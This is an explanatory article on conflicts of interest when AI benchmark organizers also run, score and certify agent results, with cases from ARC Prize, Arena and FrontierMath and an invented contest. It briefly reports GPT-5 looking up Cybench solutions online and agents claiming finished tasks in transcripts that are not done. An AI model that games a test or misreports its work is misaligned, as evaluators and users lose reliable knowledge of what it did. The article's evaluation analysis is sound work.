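# Conflicts of interest when contest organizers also certify AI agent results

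## How an AI agent contest produces a certified result

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. For example, an agent might open a software project, read the files, edit the code and run the tests. Companies and research groups compare agents by giving them the same tasks and publishing the scores. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, lists attention and investment among the rewards for topping a ranking.

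The organizer runs the contest and publishes its results. Often it also receives the publicity, holds the data used to score the agents, and declares the results valid. If it also stands to gain from a particular outcome, it has a conflict of interest, which is a reason to check the result but is not evidence of cheating.

### What a score measures

The harness is the software that gives the agent its tools, runs it on the tasks and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, logs the steps and adds up the results. A score depends on both the model and the harness. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a restrictive harness can lower a capable model's score.

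The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether a task was done and how many points it earns. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software, the scorer is a program that runs the project's test suite on the agent's repair. The repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Programs are cheap and consistent, but they reject good work that takes an unexpected form. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests looked for it at a specific one, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. A model handles open-ended work better but may give different verdicts on the same output. Human experts are the standard for judging both kinds of scorer, but they are slow and expensive.

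A transcript is the step-by-step record of what an agent did in one run. The outcome is the state the agent leaves behind, which may not match what the transcript says. For example, an agent can report at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Evaluators need the outcome to determine whether the task is done, and the transcript to help them distinguish the agent's mistakes from scoring errors.

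A benchmark is a set of tasks with answer keys, a rule for matching answers to the keys and a method for combining the results into one number. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, define a contest as a task with an objective ranking function that independent teams attempt in parallel during a fixed period. They did the work at Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, so they have an interest in the claim in their title. A leaderboard is a public ranking that may stay open for years. Entrants are the companies, teams or people whose agents or models appear on it.

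A certificate is a public statement that an entrant obtained a named result under stated rules. It can be several pages long or a single word. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* has one ranking headed "Verified", another headed "Community" and two more for its contests. A reader who uses a number from the "Verified" ranking is relying on that heading.

### From task to headline

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, and one of its results illustrates the whole process. In September 2026, it reported how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had done on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions.

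Task selection came first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public before launch. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that for the previous benchmark, the foundation had between two and ten people try each puzzle and kept only those that at least two ordinary people had solved. Choices at this stage determine what a high score can mean.

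An agent can enter in two ways. A team can submit it to the foundation's contest on Kaggle, or the foundation can run the model itself, as it does with big commercial models such as Astra. In 2026, the Kaggle contest took submissions from March 25 to November 2, and ARC Prize expected entrants to make their solutions open source. Entrants submit a complete system, which then runs without internet access on fixed hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes runs of nine hours on one graphics processor and twelve hours on four. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and the two 2026 contests together drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

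The foundation used two harnesses for the run. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's maker, which preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next. This difference was already in dispute. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected to a previous model's low score and attributed it to two settings in the harness.

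ARC Prize then scored one model at six levels of reasoning effort on each of two harnesses, which produced twelve scores ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. The best Standard score, 62.7%, came at the highest effort setting, and the best Provider Adapter score, 99.9%, came two settings lower. ARC Prize published all twelve scores with their costs. If it had published only one, readers could not have told which of the twelve it was.

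Results may be reviewed before publication. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* is a 2026 Stanford AIMS contest in forecasting which questions an AI system will get right. Its organizers freeze the ranking after the deadline and read the top submissions by hand before writing up the results. Five people are thanked in the ARC Prize post for early review, including François Chollet, who devised the benchmark. Such reviewers know the material very well, but they are not outsiders to it.

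The last step is the headline. Three days after the post, Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, focused on the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% and added that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after launch. The phrase "AGI score" fits poorly with the foundation's statement that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence. By December, the choice of harness also affected which model ranked first. Faisal reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% with a provider adapter but scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

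Contest entrants can also quote more than one score. Kaggle shows a public score while a contest is open and computes the final ranking on hidden tasks. Frieder reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, but another team, Tufa Labs, won with a lower score of 72.56%.

### The roles, and an invented contest

Eight roles recur in this process. One body can hold several of them, or different parties can divide them. A hypothetical contest shows what happens when one body combines roles.

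A company that rents out computers for running AI agents holds a software repair contest. It runs each of 40 agents once on each of 500 SWE-bench-style tasks, for a total of 20,000 runs. One entrant is the company's largest customer. The top two entries finish 2 percentage points, or 10 tasks, apart. The company holds all the transcripts and announces the winner at the launch of its new product.

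| Role | What the holder does | Holder in the invented contest |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Draws public attention to the contest or its winner | Hosting company |
| Funder | Pays for tasks, computing and prizes | Hosting company |
| Task owner | Writes or buys the tasks and answer keys and controls who sees them | Hosting company |
| Host | Supplies the machines and the harness and runs the agents | Hosting company |
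| Entrant | Puts forward an agent | 40 entrants, one of them the company's largest customer |
| Scorer | Decides whether each task was done | Hidden tests, which the hosting company runs |
| Custodian | Stores the scoring data and grants or refuses access to it | Hosting company |
| Certifier | States publicly that a result is valid under the rules | Hosting company |

Scoring data here means everything that goes into the score: tasks, answer keys, transcripts, outputs, votes and scorer decisions.

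Organisations can have ordinary reasons for combining roles. A company that already owns the machines can run the agents cheaply, and tasks are easier to keep secret when fewer organisations handle them. Real organisations have combined roles in other ways. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it also reports scores, and Arena sells evaluation services to companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues see the risk in private organisations that both build a benchmark and evaluate models on it, often while selling access or advice, because the benchmark may gradually come to favour paying clients without anyone announcing the change.

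### Interest, opportunity and misconduct

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The hosting company's primary interest is a correct ranking, and its secondary interests are the customer's fees and a good launch. These secondary interests are not improper, since any business wants to keep its customers, but the conflict exists even if no one at the company lets those interests affect the ranking.

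An opportunity is the practical ability to change the result. The National Academies discuss it as discretion, meaning how much latitude a person has over decisions that others rarely see. The hosting company has a lot of discretion because its staff decide whether a crashed run gets a second try, whether a timeout counts as a failure and whether to throw out a faulty task. If they changed ten of the runner-up's failures to passes, the lead would disappear.

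Someone can have an interest in a contest's result without having the opportunity to change it, and vice versa. An investor in one of the entrants may have no access to the contest's systems, while a contractor who knows the database password may not care who wins. The hosting company has both interest and opportunity, which strengthens the case for a check but does not establish whether it did anything wrong.

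Misconduct is an act, such as altering a score, leaking a task or giving a favoured entrant an extra attempt. The National Academies class distorted judgment as a different kind of offence that needs its own procedures. Contracts and customer lists establish an interest, and access records establish an opportunity, but an investigator can establish misconduct only by showing that somebody made an improper change.

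When organizers are accused of a conflict of interest, inviting outsiders to judge the result is a better answer than saying they would never let money affect it, as organizers tend to do. That claim may be true, but outsiders cannot see motives, and the accusation is not about motives. Outsiders can judge the result only if they have access to the scoring data.

### First-party, second-party and third-party checking

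ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies checks by who carries them out. A first-party check comes from the person or organization that provides the thing being examined, from someone who invests in it or promotes it, or from an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer who tests an agent before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

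In this vocabulary, a first-party statement that something meets its requirements is a "declaration", and only a third party's statement is "certification". Contest organizers use the words more loosely. The hosting company's status depends on what it is vouching for. It did not build the winning agent, so it could count as a third party to the agent if it did not also promote that agent at its launch. But the company produced the contest result itself, so its statement that the result is valid is a declaration, regardless of the term used on the launch slide.

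ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The hosting company's largest customer does not control it, so on paper the two are independent. But the company may lose a great deal of revenue if that customer leaves, and that alone makes its impartiality questionable. A verifier, a party separate from the organizer and entrants that checks results, needs to be both independent and impartial.

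### Why outsiders struggle to check an agent's score

People can rarely check an agent's score the way they can check an exam mark. Anyone with a pupil's exam paper and the answer key can mark it again and should reach the same total.

Agent results are hard to verify partly because a run may last for hours, and early mistakes carry forward into later steps. A correct final answer also does not show how the agent reached it. Reviewers at CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, read transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online. The answers were correct, so a scorer that only compared them with a key would have passed them. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating and setting clear rules on what agents may do.

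The test environment can also change between runs, since an agent that works on the live web will find different pages a month later. The model can change too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the EU's institutions, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Kaggle's offline runs on fixed hardware avoid both problems, but they exclude models that entrants can reach only over the internet.

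Chance also affects results. The same agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, and some variation remains even when evaluators turn off the model's random sampling. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds three times in four will pass all of three attempts only about 42% of the time. Chance can also have a large effect on a ranking. Suppose two equally good agents each always solve 300 of the invented contest's 500 tasks, never solve another 100, and solve each of the last 100 half the time. Each agent's total then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, and the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7. A single run of each would leave them ten or more tasks apart about 18% of the time. A gap like the one in the invented contest can therefore arise with no difference in skill and no interference.

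Repeating the runs would average out the luck, but it is expensive. *When Agents Fail* (2026) scheduled 35,472 attempts to give each of 72 combinations of model, harness and benchmark four tries at every task. Each of the twelve Astra scores cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, and repeating them all would cost roughly $358,000. Re-scoring stored outputs avoids the cost of re-running the agents, but it is possible only if the outputs are available.

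The custodian usually holds those records and can have good grounds for keeping them private, since a transcript normally contains the task. Sculley and colleagues would treat test material as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model, because a later model may learn from it. They accept that this makes results harder to reproduce. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so. An outsider could then judge whether the hosting company's 500 tasks were a sensible test of software repair, but would still need the company's permission to see the records and check whether the winner solved ten more tasks than the runner-up.

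## Finding out who gains from a result and who can change it

An organizer can look for conflicts of interest before a contest opens, using the contracts, customer lists and system permissions it already has. One simple way is to make a table with a row for each role and a column for each point where someone can affect the result. The task column shows who can write tasks, choose them or see them early. The entry column shows who decides which competitors may enter, with which version of an agent and with how many attempts. The scoring column shows who decides what counts as success, including what happens after a crash or a timeout. The data column shows who can alter the records or refuse access to them, and the publication column shows who decides which results come out, when, and under what heading.

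The organizer first lists who holds each role and what they gain from a particular result. The list includes parent companies, investors and large customers, because they may influence the people who make the decisions. A gain counts only if it depends on the result. A company that sells tickets to a contest earns the same whoever wins, so ticket sales give it no reason to prefer one entrant. But if a record score would help it sell more tickets next year, it gains from a high score by any entrant.

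Next, the organizer marks each holder's points of control. In the table below, "Both" means the holder gains from a particular result and can affect it. "Control" means the holder can affect the result but has no known gain from it. The table uses the invented contest from the previous section, in which the hosting company's largest customer is one of the 40 entrants.

| Role and holder | Gain from a particular result | Tasks | Entry | Scorer | Data | Publication |
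|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter: hosting company | A winner that suits its product launch | – | – | – | – | Both |
| Funder: hosting company | The customer's fees | Both | Both | – | – | – |
| Task owner: hosting company | The customer's fees | Both | – | – | – | – |
| Host: hosting company | The customer's fees | – | Both | Both | Both | – |
| Entrant: largest customer | Sales and publicity | – | Both | – | – | – |
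| Entrants: the other 39 | Sales and publicity | – | Both | – | – | – |
| Scorer: hidden tests, which the hosting company runs | The customer's fees | – | – | Both | – | – |
| Custodian: hosting company | The customer's fees | – | – | – | Both | – |
| Certifier: hosting company | The customer's fees and its launch | – | – | – | – | Both |
| Contractor with the database password | None known | – | – | – | Control | – |
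| Investor in one entrant | A more valuable stake | – | – | – | – | – |

The hosting company has a "Both" in every column, so the result depends at every stage on someone with an interest in the outcome. Every entrant also has a "Both" under entry because it picks the agent it submits. This is unavoidable, but rules on versions and attempts can deal with it. The investor gains but controls nothing, so the organizer only needs to record the stake and check that the investor doesn't acquire any control.

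A position marked "Both" gives its holder a reason to change the result and a way to do it, but the mark isn't evidence that the holder did so. To decide which of these positions matter most, the organizer can compare what each holder could change with the margin of victory, which was ten tasks in the invented contest. Changing ten verdicts would be enough to produce that margin, and so would a choice of tasks that nobody would call tampering. Suppose the customer's agent solves 80% of Python tasks and 60% of Java tasks, while its closest rival solves 70% of each. Replacing 50 Java tasks with 50 Python tasks would raise the customer's expected score by ten tasks without changing the rival's, and checking the scorer would reveal no problem.

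The organizer then has three options for each serious case marked "Both". It can remove the gain, for example by having an employee with shares in an entrant step aside. It can hand control to someone else, or keep control and let outsiders see how it uses that control. The hosting company can hardly drop its largest customer, but it could ask a university group to choose the tasks before anyone knows who will enter.

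### Arena and its customers

Arena, formerly LMArena, shows people two anonymous answers to the same request, asks which is better and ranks models by the votes. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. A month later it announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment arm, UC Investments. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), published by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company on that round, gives a valuation of $1.7 billion. Felicis and UC Investments led the Series A, and Andreessen Horowitz, The House Fund, LDVP, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed and Laude Ventures joined it. At least one of these investors, Lightspeed, also has a stake in a company that Arena ranks, having led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic in March 2025.

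Arena's revenue comes largely from the companies on its leaderboard. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by the following June. Customers pay for what they use, so these figures project recent sales over a year rather than count signed subscriptions. This matters for the interest table because an unhappy customer can cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, announced the $100 million total in *$100M in eight months* but did not break it down by customer. Without that breakdown, readers can't tell how much losing one company would hurt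 Arena.

The public casts the votes, but Arena decides which models people see, how votes become a ranking, and what it publishes. Arena is therefore marked "Both" for entry, scorer, data and publication.

Arena's answer to this concern is that a ranking nobody believes is worthless, so selling favours would destroy the product. When it announced the new company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider and called neutrality and community trust "essential to the success of our business". When it launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to reserve a sizable share of its sampling for public and open-source models.

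The argument is stronger for the paid reports than for the public ranking. A company that buys a private evaluation to find its model's weaknesses wants accurate results. But the same company also wants a high place on Arena's public leaderboard, which the big AI companies routinely cite when they launch models, according to The Next Web. This isn't evidence that Arena has moved a model up for money. Critics have objected to its private testing of unreleased models, but that dispute is mainly about entry and reporting rules, which the next section covers.

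### FrontierMath and the o3 score

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored about 2%. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. A verifier would therefore need consent from OpenAI, itself an entrant, to check a rival's score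 against the answer key.

Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's sponsorship late because its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch, but even then it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) describes how Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

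The interest table lists OpenAI as funder, task owner and entrant. For the December score, OpenAI was also host, scorer and publisher, because it ran the test itself. Epoch AI designed the benchmark and kept part of the answer key, but its funder, OpenAI, was also the entrant with the most at stake.

Epoch AI tested the released o3 and published a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025, lower than the main score OpenAI had reported in December. There are several ordinary explanations for the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing time, or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version of o3, said that the public o3 was a different model and that every released setting used less computing, according to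 an article carried by BusinessGhana. The same article notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the set of 290, those 45 answers would give o3 a score of 15.5% even if it had failed every added problem. In that case, the model, the harness or the computing time must account for the rest. None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have misused its access, although the headline score still came from a system that customers could not buy.

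A similar gap appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32%, which it got by letting the model use a Python tool, with Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI gave much the same explanations and added that it did not have full knowledge of OpenAI's methods. In both cases the company with a stake in the result reported the higher number, and outsiders could not determine how much of the difference came from each cause.

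Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that the deal "undermines the necessary conditions for meaningful and trustworthy benchmarking practices" and discusses it together with Meta's Llama 4, where a former chief scientist said that the team had fudged results. In Meta's case, an insider described an improper act, whereas the FrontierMath documents establish an interest, an opportunity and a failure to disclose them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a verbal promise not to train would not prevent a company from testing successive versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that did best, which could also inflate a score.

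### What the held-out problems can tell

Holding back some solutions makes it possible to test whether OpenAI's access helped its models. If it did, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on equally hard ones whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI was still finalizing the 50-problem set in January 2025, so it could not have checked the o3 score when it was announced. It has since published comparisons for three later models. The benchmark now consists of the original problems (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller, harder addition (Tier 4). OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions.

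| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The GPT-5 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. After the GPT-5.2 Pro run, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that neither of that model's two gaps was statistically significant.

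These results are reassuring, but they do not rule out an advantage. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Because only 53 problems were held out, a rough 95% interval for that gap runs from 5 points against OpenAI to 25 points in its favour. In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, which suggests that those problems may be easier. That difference in difficulty could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI could test this by running a rival company's model on both groups. The rival has seen neither set of solutions, so the difference between its two scores would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. An organizer starting from scratch can avoid the problem by choosing the held-out tasks at random.

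FrontierMath changed again in June 2026, when an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so funding the benchmark did not guarantee OpenAI first place.

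Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. OpenAI ran its own models for that page, which also included praise from Greg Burnham of Epoch AI and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation. The praise may be sincere, but an organizer whose staff appear in an entrant's advertising is also partly a promoter, and the interest table should list that role.

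### Hosts and sponsors with entries of their own

In August 2025, Kaggle, which Google owns, and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, where AI models play chess and other games against each other. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* lists the eight models in the opening exhibition, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google and its subsidiaries therefore promoted and hosted a contest that they also entered. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the chess leaderboard, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

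Those places are not evidence of favouritism, and chess leaves the scorer little discretion, because anyone with the list of moves can replay a game and see who won. The harness leaves more, since its designers must decide how to describe the board to a model and what to do when the model attempts an illegal move. A choice that suited the way Gemini plays could help it without anyone intending this. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that the harnesses and game environments are open source, which reduces this risk. The ranking also does not depend on a few televised games. Virtualization Review (2025) quotes Google as planning more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, which for eight models comes to over 2,800. Playing that many matches averages out luck, but a bias in the harness would recur in every match.

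AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, had a different arrangement at its World Tour Finals in Tokyo in July 2025. It let an OpenAI model compete in an exhibition against twelve human finalists on a ten-hour optimization problem. *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (Edwards, 2025) described OpenAI as a sponsor of the event. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who had once worked at OpenAI, won by about 9.5%, and the model came second.

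OpenAI was both funder and entrant, as it was with FrontierMath, but AtCoder set the problem, ran the contest and computed the scores. OpenAI stood to gain from the result and could change it only through its own entry. AtCoder still had an interest, because an organizer may hope that a sponsor will return. Neither OpenAI's defeat at AtCoder nor Gemini's success at Kaggle proves whether the organizer was biased. Organizers who need a sponsor's money can more easily divide roles this way than find a sponsor with no interest in AI.

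### Rules from sports betting

Sport has faced a similar problem for longer, because companies that take bets on matches also sponsor teams and sometimes own them. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions (the Macolin Convention), first signed in 2014, requires member countries to prevent conflicts of interest and the misuse of inside information among people and companies that provide sports betting. It lists four things these countries should restrict.

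An AI contest may have no betting, so the right-hand column below replaces taking bets with selling something whose value depends on the ranking.

| What Article 10 restricts in sport | What a similar rule would forbid in an AI contest |
|---|---|
| People who provide betting products betting on those products | Organizer's staff betting on the ranking or trading an entrant's shares before publication |
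| Abuse of a position as sponsor or part-owner of a sports organization to help manipulate a competition or misuse inside information | A sponsor using early access to tasks or answers to prepare its own entry |
| Athletes, their support staff or officials helping to set the odds for their own competition | An entrant helping to choose the task weights, human baseline or pass mark for its own contest |
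| A betting operator offering bets on a competition when it controls the organizer or a participant, or when one of them controls it | A company certifying a ranking that includes an agent from its own corporate group |

The sponsorship rule allows sponsorship but restricts abuse of a sponsor's position. It would permit OpenAI's funding of both AtCoder and FrontierMath. OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath solutions would need a rule, but a rule against misuse is hard to enforce once a sponsor has the solutions, so it is easier to withhold them from the start.

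The rule about control is stricter because it applies even without any abuse. A betting operator that owns a club may not offer bets on that club's matches, however honest both of them are. A similar rule for Game Arena would let Kaggle host the matches and let Gemini play, but someone outside Google would have to certify the ranking. The rule would not affect the invented contest, because the hosting company earns fees from its customer but does not own it. An AI contest would therefore need a further rule for customers. It could bar an organizer from certifying any result of an entrant that provides more than a fixed share of the organizer's revenue, for example 10%.

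Some of these rules may soon also be useful for actual betting on AI results, because people already bet on Arena's rankings. Article 10 also requires betting operators to report suspicious bets, which fits better with the monitoring methods discussed later.

### How far interests shift results

Medicine has the most evidence on this question. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that summarizes medical research, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as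 often (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they did somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who checked only whether each study followed good procedure would therefore have missed the difference. It could have come from choices that such a check would not reveal, such as comparing a drug with a weak competitor or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

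The review can't show that bias caused all of the difference, because sponsors were not assigned to studies at random and manufacturers may fund products that are more likely to work. It also measures how often results were favourable, not how much a sponsor's interest inflated them, so dividing an AI company's score by 1.27 to correct it would be a mistake. However, an AI company that tests its own model makes the same kind of choices as a sponsor. It chooses the harness, the computing budget and the rival models for comparison, and it can do this competently and still favour itself.

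*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) covers a case closer to AI contests, a survey of 57 computational biology papers in which researchers compared their own method with others. In every paper, the researchers' own method came out best on all or most of the measures, which cannot be true of every method in a field. Papers that used more measures were less likely to report that their method was best on all of them. Norel and colleagues attribute the pattern to information leaking from the test data, methods fitted too closely to that data, and selective reporting, and they recommend that someone else assess the methods.

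Some of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Researchers seldom write papers about methods that lose, and journals seldom publish them, so even honest comparisons would mostly favor the author's method. The survey also had no independent test of the same methods, so it could not measure how much each author had overstated. The paper has a conflict of interest too, because Stolovitzky had founded DREAM, a series of contests that offers the outside assessment the paper recommends. Others can easily check the count of 57 papers, which is a good reason to take it seriously despite that conflict.

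For AI, both self-reported FrontierMath scores were higher than Epoch AI's, at 25% against 10% and 32% against 11%. Two cases are too few to estimate a typical gap, and differences in model version and computing explain at least part of these two. Together with the medical evidence, they support treating a self-reported score as the best the company could obtain under conditions it chose, but not as false.

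### Whether reputation is enough

Organizers often reply, with some justification, that cheating would be foolish because a leaderboard depends on its reputation. xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch AI still published a score of 2% on Tier 4. It had signed no confidentiality agreement and had kept the right to publish whatever it found. After the criticism in January 2025, it also promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the start, and its FrontierMath pages now state OpenAI's role.

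But that correction came only after a contractor complained in public, and by then the o3 score had been in the news for weeks. An organizer's reputation suffers only for what people find out. The errors in FrontierMath were honest mistakes, as far as anyone knows, yet they lasted from November 2024 to June 2026 in one of the most closely watched benchmarks in AI. Most outsiders could not see the benchmark's problems, so they had little chance of noticing the errors. A deliberate change to a few private verdicts would be even harder to spot.

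For reputation to keep an organizer honest, disappointed users also need somewhere else to go. The Next Web reports that Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, shut down in March 2026. This frees Arena from some pressure from AI companies, since one that dislikes its ranking cannot easily take its business to another crowdsourced leaderboard. But readers who lose trust in Arena also have no close substitute. It is hard to tell from outside which effect is stronger.

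Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend long-term funding for evaluation outside the leading AI companies, with held-out test sets under strict access controls. They name Epoch AI among the organizations that already do part of this work. Using an outside evaluator removes one "Both" from the table, but FrontierMath had an outside evaluator from the beginning, and an entrant still owned the problems. If an entrant also pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a financial reason to please that entrant, as financial auditors do with the companies that pay them.

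The hosting company in the invented contest could make the same appeal to its good name. That reputation would be a fair reason to trust the company on what customers can observe, such as whether its machines stay up. But it would give readers little reason to trust a ten-task lead when only the company can see the transcripts.

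## Setting rules on entries and reporting before results are known

A ranking can mislead even when every score is correct if the organizer decides, after seeing some results, which attempts count, when the contest stops or which scores appear. Choosing which results to publish after seeing them is called selective reporting.

In the invented contest, an agent's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 tasks. Suppose the hosting company let its largest customer run its agent five times and counted only the best run. The customer would gain about 6 tasks on average, more than half of the ten-task lead, without improving its agent. A verifier who re-scored the winning run would find nothing wrong, because the problem lies in the four unpublished runs. Rules against this are easiest to agree on before the contest, because afterwards every entrant knows which rules would lower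 its rank.

### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon discovered that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes how the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. That version dropped from second place to fifth under style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Arena then tested the standard version, which came 32nd. The 30-place gap between the two versions probably overstates their difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal scores.

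Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed reports of uneven quality to unfinished implementations. Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers being judged. In a statement reposted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. Yann LeCun, the former chief scientist who said results had been fudged, explained nine months later that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

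The 1417 score reflected Arena voters' preference for the experimental version's answers, and Meta's announcement called that version experimental. But many readers would have assumed they could download the model that earned the score. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier set of rules, required a listed endpoint (the connection through which Arena reaches a model) to stay unchanged while on the leaderboard. A rule like that stops a company from swapping models after entry, but it doesn't ensure that the entry is the model customers get.

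### Private variants and unequal access

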